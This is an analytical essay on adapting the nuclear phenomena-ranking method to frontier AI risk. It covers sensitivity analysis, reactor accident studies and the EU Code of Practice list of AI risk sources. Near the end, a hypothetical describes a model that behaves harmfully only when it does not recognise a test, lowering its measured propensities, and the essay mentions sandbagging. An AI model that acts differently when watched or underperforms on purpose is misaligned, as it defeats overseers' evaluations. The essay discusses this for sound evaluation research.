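# Whether the behaviour of frontier AI can be split into separate phenomena and ranked

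## What a phenomena ranking is and what it assumes

In a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT), experts list the phenomena in a defined accident scenario and rank each by its effect on a chosen safety measure and by how well they understand it. Nuclear engineers in the United States devised the method in the late 1980s to decide which processes in a reactor accident deserved experiments and detailed calculation. Frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the products built on them, pose a similar problem. Their behaviour depends on their skills, tendencies and permissions, and nobody has time to test all of these to the same depth. Testers could use a ranking to decide where to focus, provided that the behaviour divides into parts that experts can sensibly rank one by one.

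### How a panel builds the table

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still sponsors such exercises. According to the NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* (2024), each starts with a clearly defined technical issue and a literature review, and then a panel of experts proposes phenomena and ranks them. Published versions number the steps differently but follow much the same order.

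The panel limits its ranking to one accident in one plant. *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, by Hanson, Wilson and colleagues, explains that the processes that matter, and even the safety measures of interest, can differ between accidents and between reactor designs. Their own table covered only a hypothetical complete break of a coolant pipe in the Savannah River Site's L-Reactor, a production reactor rather than a commercial power plant.

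The panel also chooses a figure of merit, the single outcome by which it judges importance. For loss-of-coolant accidents in commercial reactors, this is usually the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, which American rules limit to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The choice can depend on what data are available. Hanson and colleagues considered four candidates for the opening seconds of the accident they were studying. The least restrictive was keeping the core in a shape that water could still cool, but they doubted that enough experimental data existed to evaluate it. They chose the onset of significant voids (pockets of steam in the coolant), a stricter limit for which they expected adequate data.

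Next the panel divides the accident into time phases and the plant into components, then asks what could happen in each component during each phase. Gol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh's *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis* (2006) splits the accident that follows a large pipe break into three phases. During blowdown, which lasts about 12 seconds, coolant escapes through the break. During refill, which lasts about 20 seconds, emergency water fills the bottom of the vessel. During reflood, which lasts between 20 and 300 seconds, the water rises through the core and quenches it. A longer, more complicated accident needs more divisions. *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRT) for Fukushima-daiichi Accident* (2013), a Japanese study of the 2011 meltdowns, has four time phases and sixteen subsystems.

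The word "phenomenon" has a broad meaning in this work. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues also apply it to processes, component functions, conditions and states, and remark that of seven typical entries only one, flashing (the sudden boiling of water when its pressure drops), is a phenomenon in the strict sense. This broad usage makes it less odd to list a model's skill, or its access to the internet, in such a table. It also makes it easier for entries to overlap, since one may describe a process and another the condition that produces it. Hanson and colleagues make separating cause from effect part of the panel's work.

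The panel then ranks the phenomena. NRC's *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)* (2007), which concerns a planned gas-cooled reactor, defines "high" as a controlling influence on the figure of merit, "medium" as a moderate one and "low" as a small one. The ranks are expert judgements, and panels take steps to make them more rigorous. Hanson and colleagues had three panels independently score the phenomena from 1 to 9, then compared the results item by item. When discussion did not settle a disagreement, they kept the item and gave it the highest rank proposed. About 27% of the plausible phenomena ended with a rank of 5 or more. Ranks could also change between phases. Pump performance scored 5 in the first two seconds or so and 7 once emergency cooling had taken over, though the team had also changed the figure of merit between the two phases.

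Each phenomenon also gets a rank for how well it is understood, because new experiments should focus on phenomena that are both important and poorly understood. Decay heat, which the fuel keeps giving off after the chain reaction stops, strongly affects cladding temperature, but engineers can predict it well, so Gol-Mohamad and colleagues rate its importance high and its uncertainty low.

Gol-Mohamad and colleagues include a further step in which analysts check the experts' ranking with sensitivity calculations. In the simplest kind, an analyst runs a computer simulation of the accident, changes one input within its plausible range, such as the conductivity of the fuel, and records how much the peak cladding temperature changes. Repeating this for each input and ordering the inputs by the size of the temperature change gives a one-at-a-time ranking.

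The PIRT began as step 3 of a fourteen-step method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU). *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) outlined the method, and the NRC published it in full in 1989. CSAU supported a 1988 rule change that let plant owners replace deliberately pessimistic accident calculations with realistic, "best-estimate" ones if they stated the uncertainty of the result. The table was needed because quantifying the uncertainty of every process would have cost too much. *The role of the PIRT process in experiments, code development* (Wilson and Boyack, 1998) reports that engineers later used the PIRT more broadly, to set out what a simulation program must be able to model and in what order of importance.

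### The AI counterparts of reactor phenomena

The candidate entries for an AI system fall under a few headings. The European Union's list of AI risk sources also uses three of them: capability, propensity and affordance. A capability is something a model can do when it tries and has good prompts and tools, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in an unfamiliar web server. A propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way in a given kind of situation, such as how often it rewrites a test that its program has failed instead of fixing the program.

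An affordance is what the deployment lets a model do, which depends on its tools, permissions, computing power and degree of human oversight. A model allowed to delete files on a company's live server without asking anyone has an affordance that the same model lacks in a chat window. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A simple scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer terminal, returns the output to the model and repeats until the task ends.

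The figure of merit would be the probability of a specified harm, such as an AI agent working on a company's network destroying the company's records. The scenario would fix the model, the deployment and the kind of users.

### Three conditions for ranking items one by one

Anyone can rank a list, but the ranks mean what readers take them to mean only if three things are true of the items.

Experts must be able to tell the items apart. Besides separate definitions, they need a way to measure each item without measuring the others, and a way to change one without changing the rest. The AI terms have distinct definitions, but a test may measure several of them at once. A model that refuses to attack a server gets zero on a hacking test however skilled it is, and a poorly designed scaffold can also cause a zero.

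The effects of the items must also roughly add up. *Interactions and computer experiments* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2022) gives an exact definition. An outcome is additive if, for any two settings of the factors, the changes from moving each factor alone from its value in one setting to its value in the other sum to the change from moving all the factors together. Any difference is an interaction, a part of the outcome that depends on a combination of factors and that nobody can attribute to a single one. Factors are separable if they are distinct, can be varied one at a time and have effects that roughly add up.

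Finally, the order must hold across the settings of interest. A ranking made for one deployment is of little help in another where its top item falls to the bottom. Even reactor phenomena met these conditions only in part, so nuclear engineers keep the scenario narrow. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues warn that a PIRT becomes difficult to develop when a panel considers several reactor types or accidents at once.

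The conditions are connected. If the effects add up exactly, moving a factor between two given values changes the outcome by the same amount whatever the values of the other factors, so a one-at-a-time ranking is the same from every starting point. Without additivity, the ranking may reflect the starting point more than the system. Saltelli and Annoni, in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), found that varying one factor at a time was nevertheless the most popular form of sensitivity analysis in the literature. Saltelli (2016) reports that with ten factors, this method leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. The figure comes from treating each factor's range as one side of a cube, with the starting point at the centre. Moves along one axis at a time never leave the ball that just touches the cube's faces. That ball fills about half the cube in three dimensions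 and 0.25% of it in ten.

### Splitting the variation into shares

Statisticians have a standard way to measure how far an outcome is from additive. Call the outcome Y and the factors X₁, X₂ and so on, and suppose that the factors vary independently of one another. Then one can write

Y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + …

f₀ is the average outcome over all settings. Each fᵢ is the main effect of one factor Xᵢ, which is the average outcome when Xᵢ has a given value, minus f₀. Each fᵢⱼ is what a pair of factors adds beyond f₀ and their two main effects, and the remaining terms do the same for triples and larger groups. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) describes how the variance of Y, the usual measure of its spread, splits in the same way into a part for each factor, a part for each pair, and so on.

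Dividing a factor's own part by the whole gives its first-order share:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the first-order share of Xᵢ, we average the outcome over everything else at each value of Xᵢ (this is E[Y | Xᵢ]), measure the variance of that average as Xᵢ varies, and divide by the total variance. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) equivalently describes this share as the fraction by which we expect the variance to fall once we learn Xᵢ and hold it fixed. In a purely additive system, the first-order shares sum to 1. *The Uranie platform* (2018) notes that a sum below 1 indicates interactions.

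One could go on to compute a share for every pair and every larger group, but d factors have 2ᵈ − 1 such shares, which for thirty factors is more than a billion. Analysts therefore rarely go beyond pairs, and use instead a total-effect share, which counts a factor's main effect together with every interaction it takes part in:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total-effect share of Xᵢ is the variance in the outcome when only Xᵢ changes and all the other factors are held fixed, averaged over the settings of those other factors and divided by the total variance. An interaction between two factors counts towards both of their total-effect shares, so the shares sum to more than 1 whenever interactions exist. A study can safely leave out a factor whose total-effect share is tiny, but a tiny first-order share isn't enough to justify this, because the factor may affect the outcome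 entirely through interactions.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an AI agent causes a certain harm only if it attempts a harmful action, succeeds in it, and has the access that the action requires. Let p be its propensity to make the attempt, either 0.01 or 0.20. Let c be its success rate when it tries, a measure of capability, either 0.1 or 0.5. Let a be access, an affordance, which is 0 when the deployment blocks the action and 1 when it allows it. The probability of harm is then the product

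H = p × c × a

The three factors are fully distinct, so any problem with the ranking must come from how they combine. The table shows how much H rises or falls when an analyst switches one factor to its other value and keeps the other two fixed.

| Starting point | Harm at the start | Switch p | Switch c | Switch a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, c = 0.1, a = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| p = 0.01, c = 0.1, a = 1 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
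| p = 0.20, c = 0.1, a = 1 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| p = 0.20, c = 0.5, a = 1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.100 |

An analyst who started from the low setting in the top row would report that only access affects harm. Once access is granted, propensity has the largest effect and access the smallest. For a model that often makes the attempt but seldom succeeds, capability comes first and propensity narrowly last. From the high setting, where the harm is 0.10, removing access cuts it by 0.10, lowering propensity cuts it by 0.095 and lowering capability cuts it by 0.08. Those cuts sum to 0.275, nearly three times the harm there was to remove. Each of the three safeguards would prevent most of the harm if it were the only one, so it makes no sense to add their effects together.

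When we average over all the settings, the result no longer depends on a starting point. If the eight combinations are equally likely, the average harm is 0.01575 and the shares are as follows.

| Factor | First-order share | Total-effect share |
|---|---|---|
| Access (a) | 24% | 62% |
| Propensity (p) | 19% | 56% |
| Success rate (c) | 10% | 38% |

The main effects together explain about 53% of the variance, and interactions explain the remaining 47%. Interactions that involve access account for about 38 of those 47 percentage points. Predicting harm from the main effects alone gives a probability of 0.056 for the high setting, where the true figure is 0.10, and −0.025 for the low setting, which is impossible because a probability can't be negative.

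Both columns rank access first, propensity second and capability last, so the averages yield an order. That order applies to a population of deployments in which half have access and half do not. It would be a poor guide for someone who is responsible for one deployment and knows whether access is on.

### Logarithms and on-off gates

A product has an obvious remedy. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so as long as p, c and a are all above zero,

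log H = log p + log c + log a

and the effects add up exactly. Consider only the deployments with access. Raising propensity from 0.01 to 0.20 multiplies the harm by 20, and raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies it by 5, whatever the other factor is. In base-10 logarithms these are steps of 1.30 and 0.70, and together they make up the whole distance of 2 between a harm of 0.001 and one of 0.10. Propensity now outranks capability from every starting point, including the one in the third row of the table where capability had seemed four times as important.

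Borgonovo and colleagues call this kind of interaction removable, because a change of scale that keeps outcomes in the same order makes the effects additive. Changing the scale also changes the question, because factors are now ranked by how many times they multiply the harm. A doubling from one in a million then counts as much as a doubling from one in ten. That may suit a comparison of safeguards when nobody knows the baseline. Anyone who has to estimate how much harm to expect needs the original scale, where the interactions remain.

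Taking logarithms fails once access is included, because the harm is zero when a = 0 and zero has no logarithm. No other change of scale would work either. When access is off, H is zero whatever p is, so a change in p has no effect on any scale. If the effects were additive, the same change in p would also have no effect when access is on. But with access on and a success rate of 0.5, raising p takes the harm from 0.005 to 0.10, and no scale that keeps different outcomes distinct can make those two values equal. Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that no change of scale can remove an interaction that arises because a system follows one formula in one region and another formula elsewhere, as a system with an on-off gate does.

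Real controls are rarely perfect, so "off" could be treated as a small leak instead of zero. Logarithms then work again, but the rank of access depends on the size of the leak, which hardly anyone can measure. Opening the gate is a step of 3 on the logarithmic scale if the leak is one in a thousand and a step of 6 if it is one in a million, although the expected harm with the gate shut is negligible in both cases.

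It is usually better to remove the gate from the list and rank the other factors separately for each of its positions. In the example, there is nothing to rank when access is off. When access is on, propensity accounts for about half of the variance in harm on the original scale, capability accounts for 27%, and the share from their interaction falls to 22%. The 2007 NRC panel did much the same for its gas-cooled reactor, giving a phenomenon more than one evaluation when it was important in one type of accident and unimportant in another.

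## How separable the phenomena were in nuclear loss-of-coolant analysis

Nuclear engineers built the first PIRT for the large-break loss-of-coolant accident, in which a main coolant pipe breaks, and have since simulated that accident thousands of times. The simulations can show how distinct the phenomena on the experts' lists were, how close their effects were to additive, and whether the experts ranked them correctly.

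### Phenomena as terms in equations

A program that simulates a reactor accident, which engineers call a code, divides the plant into small volumes and tracks the mass, momentum and energy of the water and steam in each. These quantities change through flow between neighbouring volumes, exchange between steam and water, and exchange with walls and fuel rods. Each kind of transfer is a term in an equation and has its own formula, usually fitted to experiments. Engineers can therefore easily vary the phenomena one at a time in the code. For example, they can multiply the friction between steam and water by 1.2 and leave every other formula unchanged, which would be impossible in a real pipe.

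The balance equations also provide a check on the experts' lists. *Physical Phenomena in Nuclear Thermal Hydraulics and Current Status* (D'Auria, Aksan and Glaeser, 2021) lists 116 phenomena for water-cooled reactors, drawn from 68 documents that two international nuclear agencies issued over three decades. *Nuclear Thermal-Hydraulic Phenomena* (D'Auria and Bestion, 2022) compares this list with one derived from the equations and from how quantities such as pressure change during an accident. It reports no major contradiction for the one class of reactor it considers. The derived list included many more local processes, while the experts' list better identified special components that need their own models.

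Some of the 116 entries overlap, despite the agreement between the lists. The entries include whole phases of an accident, such as blowdown and reflood, components, such as the tanks that supply emergency water, and local processes, such as friction between a wall and the fluid. Reflood and the rewetting of hot fuel rods have separate entries, although rewetting is much of what happens during reflood. A panel that ranked every entry would therefore count some of the physics twice. The items that experts rank often combine several terms from the equations, even though the terms themselves are separate.

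### Seven inputs out of twenty-one

Steck, Berman and Byers (1980), in *Uncertainty Analysis for a PWR Loss-of-Coolant Accident*, used adjustable formulas of this kind at Sandia Laboratories, years before the PIRT existed. They simulated the blowdown phase after a complete break of a main pipe in a plant modelled on Zion 1. They examined 21 inputs in fewer than 200 runs, then fitted twelve simple formulas to the results, making different statistical choices each time. The same seven inputs appeared in all twelve formulas.

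Three properties of the fuel affected the peak cladding temperature most. Moving each by about a sixth of its plausible range changed that temperature by roughly 44°C for the width of the gap between fuel and cladding, 33°C for the peaking factor (how much more power the hottest spot produces than the core average) and 22°C for the fuel's thermal conductivity. All three affect how much heat the hottest fuel holds when the pipe breaks. The other four inputs were heat transfer through a film of steam, friction in the steam-water mixture, the difference in speed between steam and water, and reactor power.

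Much of the behaviour looks separable. When Steck and colleagues varied inputs one at a time, the order and size of the effects of the seven leading inputs agreed well with the full study. Their recommended formula explained 93.5% of the variation across the runs used to fit it. Only two of its eleven terms multiplied different inputs together, and both involved only the fuel properties. However, the formula predicted the logarithm of the temperature, and this change of scale may have hidden some of the interaction between inputs.

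The order depended heavily on how far each input could plausibly vary. A 1% increase in reactor power raised the peak temperature by about 4°C, more than a 1% change in any of the other six inputs. But operators know reactor power well, so the study varied it by only 6% either way, while the peaking factor could vary by about 30%. Over these ranges, power ranked last of the seven inputs. The ranking therefore combined the strength of each effect with the engineers' uncertainty about the input, and better measurements of the fuel would have changed it even though the physics stayed the same.

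Some inputs mattered much more in some conditions than in others. The discharge coefficient sets how fast coolant rushes out through the break. Lowering it from its usual value had more than six times the effect of raising it by a comparable step. The reaction between hot cladding and steam had almost no effect until temperatures approached 2,000°F (about 1,090°C). Above that, the heat it released could speed it up further, and in one run the temperature passed 2,400°F (about 1,320°C) and the computer code failed. Because of a programming error, the main set of runs had never varied this reaction. When Steck and colleagues tried to add it to their formulas afterwards, the results made no sense, so they left it out and discussed it separately.

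This exception is important, even though it is outside the table and a ranking based on typical runs would put it near the bottom. The reaction becomes significant near the legal limit of 2,200°F, where a regulator most needs the answer.

### How nearly the effects added up

Later studies measured the interactions directly, using the variance shares defined earlier. In *Sensitivity Analysis by the Use of a Surrogate Model in LB-LOCA*, Joucla, Probst and Fouet (2007) simulated L2-5, a large-break experiment at LOFT, a small test reactor. They started with 42 inputs and kept the 11 that mattered in a rough first analysis. Calculating the shares takes hundreds of thousands of evaluations, too many for a slow accident code, so they ran the code 121 times and fitted a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation, to the results.

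*Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments* (2018) applies similar methods to a break of intermediate size, with 27 inputs and a surrogate fitted to 500 runs. The surrogate treats 11 inputs individually and the other 16 as a group.

| | Large break | Intermediate break |
|---|---|---|
| Largest main effect | Fuel conductivity, 36% | Friction between steam and water in the hot legs, 59% |
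| Sum of the main effects | About 94% | 85% |
| Interactions | 1.5% for the largest pair | 4% in total among three inputs |
| Inputs not treated individually | Left out after the first analysis | 9.7%, including their interactions |

(The hot legs are the pipes that carry hot water from the core to the steam generators.)

Interactions account for a small part of the variance in both studies, compared with 47% in the invented AI example, where harm was the product of three factors. By this measure, the large-break accident is close to the additive case, in which phenomena can be reliably ranked one at a time.

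There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Joucla and colleagues studied only the first temperature peak, and when they tested their surrogate on 221 new runs, its prediction for one was off by more than 230°C. If a rare combination of inputs caused that error, shares computed from the surrogate would omit the combination's effect. *Numerical studies of space filling designs* (2013) describes strong interactions between inputs in simulations of a large break with the same family of codes, and makes detecting them a first objective.

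The intermediate-break study also found that raising the hot-leg friction raised the cladding temperature only until the friction coefficient reached about 2. Greater friction keeps water from draining back from the steam generators to the core, and by that point the water had apparently stopped returning. The input that explained 59% of the variance therefore had no influence in part of its range, and a one-at-a-time study that started in that part would have ranked it near zero.

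The two studies also differed in which input ranked first. It was fuel conductivity for the large break and friction in the hot legs for the intermediate break. The studies varied different inputs in different plants, so break size alone can't explain the difference, but the contrast fits the engineers' practice of making a new table for each scenario.

### Panels that disagreed

Different panels produced different tables even for the same scenario. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues compared several recent tables for a large break in similar plants, each with four circuits carrying coolant between the reactor and its steam generators. They called the large differences between the tables "a serious issue".

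Part of the trouble was that "phenomenon" had a broad meaning. The first table covered mostly physical processes, but later panels used the word more widely, and some included initial conditions, such as the state of the plant just before the break. Panels can't agree on ranks unless they rank the same things. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues proposed a shared master list as a handbook for experts. An existing international list of 67 phenomena covered only phenomena in the strict sense.

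The American reactor maker Westinghouse produced rankings that agreed more closely. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004) reviews the company's method and describes the differences between its tables for two-loop, three-loop and four-loop plants as minor and reasonable. Rankings for plants of another maker's design also differed only slightly, except for one significant difference over heat transfer, which NRC staff checked with their own calculations. Westinghouse made all these tables for use with the same code, and their consistency suggests that much of the disagreement elsewhere came from the panels' methods and definitions rather than from differences between the plants. It is weaker evidence that the ranks were right, since one company's tables can share the same mistakes.

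Experts can also misjudge what matters to a calculation. Steck and colleagues remarked that a trained nuclear engineer might have expected the flow through the break and the heat flux at which a rod stops cooling efficiently to be important, but neither was among the top seven inputs. Westinghouse's table includes flow through the break among nine significant models, but it covers the whole accident and the Sandia study covered only blowdown, so the two results need not conflict.

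One response is to base more of the ranking on calculation. Buongiorno and Yurko (2011), in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis*, argue that engineers who trace uncertainties through a safety code should rank processes by their influence within that code. A panel may know which processes dominate in a real reactor without knowing which formulas most affect the code's output. But this method will give a low rank to any process that the code leaves out or models badly, however important it is in the plant.

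### Ranking by pairs

Some panels tried to make expert judgement more orderly. In *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems* (1990), Dimenna and Larson adopted the analytic hierarchy process, a method that Thomas Saaty developed for complex decisions. Experts compare two items at a time and say how much more important one is. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues later used it for a large break at LOFT because few experts were available. The researchers note that people compare two items well but get steadily worse at ranking as a group grows beyond four or five items.

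Dimenna and Larson explain the arithmetic using the example of choosing a car. The buyer compares three criteria in a matrix, where each entry gives the importance of the row's criterion relative to the column's.

| | Price | Comfort | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Comfort | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| Service | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The method looks for a set of weights w that the matrix M only stretches, so that

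M w = λ w

where λ is a single number. Such a w is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the method uses the one with the largest λ. Here the weights are 0.63 for price, 0.22 for comfort and 0.15 for service, and λ is about 3.11. If the judgements were perfectly consistent, every entry would be the ratio of two weights and λ would be exactly 3, the number of criteria. These judgements are slightly inconsistent. Price counts four times as much as comfort, and comfort twice as much as service, so price should count eight times as much as service, but the buyer said three. The method tolerates this and uses the excess in λ to measure the inconsistency.

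The buyer then compares three cars in the same way on each criterion, multiplies each car's score by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results. When the comparisons use a scale of 1 to 5, car A gets 0.43, car B 0.29 and car C 0.28. When they use Saaty's own scale of 1 to 9, the same verbal judgements give 0.53, 0.23 and 0.24, so B and C change places. Dimenna and Larson expected such reversals to matter little in larger problems, and advised against drawing distinctions between items with nearly equal scores.

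The addition in the last step is a bigger problem for separability. Each item has a fixed score and the scores are added up, so interactions can enter only through the experts' judgement of each pair. Dimenna and Larson therefore warn that the experts must understand how the phenomena interact with one another and with the plant, and they say that no such method is "a magic formula or crystal ball". Their own reactor example was an accident in which the steam generators lose their water supply. The work began with a detailed account of how the accident would unfold, and they ranked phenomena by their effect on keeping the core under water.

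### From separate calculations to joint sampling

Under its earlier licensed method, Westinghouse varied the contributors to uncertainty individually, calculated how the peak cladding temperature responded to each, and combined the results into a response surface, a formula used in place of the code. It could then draw thousands of random cases from the formula. But the inputs interacted, so their effects did not simply add up as the method assumed, and the company had to include an extra temperature allowance, called superposition uncertainty, for the error of combining effects it had calculated separately.

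Westinghouse's newer method, the Automated Statistical Treatment of Uncertainty Method (ASTRUM), drops that allowance. Each run draws random values for all the sampled inputs at once, including the type and size of the break, and then simulates the accident without interruption. According to the NRC evaluation, the older method needed the allowance because it handled uncertainties in modules, whereas a continuous calculation already includes their combined effect.

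Order statistics, the study of ranked samples, then supplies an upper bound. The usual American standard is "95/95", meaning 95% confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of possible outcomes. Suppose that T is the temperature below which 95% of outcomes lie. One random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below T, and N independent runs all fall below it with probability 0.95ᴺ. The highest result therefore reaches T with a confidence of

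1 − 0.95ᴺ

The probability that the highest result reaches at least the 95th percentile of the output is 94.9% with 58 random runs and 95.2% with 59. An analyst who wants a bound on one output can therefore run the code 59 times and take the highest result. ASTRUM uses 124 runs because it must bound three outputs at once: the peak temperature and two measures of cladding oxidation.

The argument does not depend on how the inputs combine. Their effects may add, multiply or switch one another on and off, and the number of runs is the same for ten inputs as for a hundred. A response surface needs more runs as inputs are added. Steck and colleagues estimated that theirs needed about 20 runs for each important input.

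*Comparison of Realistic Large Break LOCA Analyses of a 3-Loop Westinghouse Plant* (Frepoli, Muftuoglu and colleagues, 2004) applied both methods to one plant, using the same plant model and code. The 95th-percentile peak temperature was 1171°C (2140°F) with the response surface and 1045°C (1913°F) with joint sampling. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the removal of the superposition uncertainty. With the legal limit at about 1204°C, the change of method alone raised the plant's calculated margin from 33°C to 159°C.

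The 126°C that Frepoli and colleagues measured is closer to the extra margin needed when the parts are treated separately. It does not measure the size of the interactions, because most of it was an allowance that engineers had added when they did not know how large the interactions were. It is therefore compatible with the small shares that Joucla and colleagues found. Those shares also describe variance over the whole range of outcomes, while a licence depends on the hottest few per cent.

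Joint sampling also has a drawback, because the bound it gives is usually too high. Shockling (2015), in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, pooled 2,725 Westinghouse results and treated them as the complete set of possible outcomes, which made the true 95th percentile 966°C. He then drew 59 results at random, took the highest as the bound, and repeated this 10,000 times. The bound was too low in 5% of the trials, as the theory predicts, but on average it was 83°C too high. Larger samples reduced this excess because the analyst could use a result below the highest. With 181 runs, the analyst could use the fifth-highest, and the excess fell to about 39°C.

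### What rescued the ranking

The reactor tables remained usable despite overlapping entries, disagreeing panels and arithmetic that ignored interactions, because engineers used them only to decide what to test and vary. Once an input was in the sample, its exact rank had no effect on the calculated temperature, so a panel that ranked the fifth item third did no harm.

The dangerous mistake was to drop something that mattered, and analysts had defences against it. The L-Reactor panels, for example, ranked disputed items high. The intermediate-break study, *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments*, still varied as a group the 16 inputs that had failed its screen, which revealed their 9.7% share. Such defences can fail, as in the Sandia study, where a programming error had removed the reaction between cladding and steam before any ranking began.

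A computer code then recombined the parts. Engineers had independent reasons to trust it because they compared it with separate-effects tests, which isolate one or a few phenomena, and integral tests, which run a scaled-down plant through much of an accident. Westinghouse's documents list the high-ranked phenomena and the tests that cover each one. The integral tests are the most relevant to separability, because a code can combine formulas wrongly even if each is correct in isolation.

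Regulators questioned this recombination. When Westinghouse proposed a successor to ASTRUM for breaks of all sizes, NRC staff pointed out that the company had validated the code with its formulas at their standard values, whereas a plant analysis varied them at random. They also asked whether a small change in one input might make the simulated accident unfold quite differently. Westinghouse's *Requests for Additional Information* (2013) reports that the company responded by simulating a large integral test, with a full-height heated core, many times while varying the formulas as it would for a plant. The company conceded that some accidents can be highly sensitive to small changes, for example when water trapped in the low bends of the pipes clears at random. But it argued that order statistics need only a continuous distribution of outcomes, and can therefore still be used when there are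 thresholds and even some chaos.

That argument defends the statistics, but it doesn't show that the code is accurate. As Shockling stresses, a 95/95 bound applies to what the code predicts, so it is only as relevant to a real plant as the code is representative of one. The reactor engineers could work with a rough list because they had a tested account of how its items combine. AI risk models would have to provide such an account for a list of capabilities, propensities and affordances.

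## The European Union's list of AI risk sources as a candidate list of phenomena

Reactor panels could draw on lists of phenomena that international agencies had compiled over decades. The nearest equivalent for AI is a list of 37 factors that can make an advanced model dangerous, in an appendix to a European code of practice.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that independent experts wrote the Code and that companies may sign it to show they comply with the Act. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The drafters expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to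 a statement that accompanies *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the part of the Code that covers those duties. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

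The list is Appendix 1.3 of the safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The table lists every entry in shortened form.

| Heading | Entries |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | Offensive hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; serious infringement of fundamental rights; manipulating, persuading or deceiving; operating autonomously; learning new tasks; long-term planning; self-reasoning; evading human oversight; replicating, improving or modifying itself; automating AI research; handling several media; using tools; controlling physical systems |
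| Propensities (10) | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities harmfully; "hallucinating" or spreading misinformation; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; lawlessness; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; colluding with other AI systems; conflict or poor coordination with them |
| Affordances and other sources (13) | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; removable guardrails; vulnerability to theft; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the surroundings; lack of transparency; interactions with other AI systems; inappropriate use |

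### What companies must do with the list

A company that signs must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of the kinds in the table, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, which is the main use of the list. The company compiles possible risks, analyses the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic. For each risk it identifies, it then writes scenarios, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. Its report to the AI Office must describe the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances.

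The Code already contains much of a PIRT, including the scenario, the list and a figure of merit in the form of probability and severity, but not the ranking. It does not require a company to say which sources matter most for a scenario, or which it understands least. However, one rule favours the capabilities heading. Companies must normally set tiers of risk that help them decide whether to proceed with a model. They must define these tiers by capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. The rule does not mention affordances.

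Samwald and colleagues define a risk source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors". The wording closely follows the international standard vocabulary for risk management, which the review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) quotes. Ziosi also helped to draft the Code. Under this definition, a factor belongs on the list even if it does nothing by itself. This suits a checklist, where an omission is the worst error and an overlap causes only some repeated work, but it suits a ranking less well because overlapping entries count the same cause twice.

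### Entries that overlap

The ability to use tools is a capability, and access to tools is an affordance, but evaluators can't test the ability without granting access, so the score depends on which tools they provide. Autonomy also appears twice, as the capability to operate autonomously and as an example given for the level of human oversight. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission gives five examples of entries relevant to AI agents: autonomy, long-term planning, access to tools, human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. The examples don't include the capability to use tools, though an agent could do very little without it.

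The European Union's list includes deception both as a capability and as part of a propensity, the tendency to use capabilities harmfully. The definitions are distinct, but in a test, a model's skill at deception affects how often evaluators notice it. If two models deceive users equally often but one is much better at it, evaluators will catch that model less often and may give it a lower propensity score.

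The entry for self-reasoning can distort measurements of other entries because it includes a model's ability to tell when it is being evaluated. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model behaves harmfully in 10% of the situations it does not recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will measure harmful behaviour in 1% of them. Getting better at recognising tests could therefore lower a model's measured values for several propensities without changing its behaviour in real use. It could also lower other capability scores if the model sandbags (underperforms on purpose).

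Some entries contain others. A model that resists changes to its goals, or colludes with another model against its instructions, is misaligned with human intent, but both behaviours have their own entries. Lawlessness and discriminatory bias fall largely under misalignment with human values. A panel that ranked all of these would repeat the double counting of reflood and the rewetting of fuel rods. The broad entry would nearly always rank at least as high as its parts, so its rank would not help anyone decide what to test.

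The European Union lists unreliable performance as a propensity, but it could equally be a limit on capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it). An unreliable model has a capability but does not always show it, and a test score directly measures only performance.

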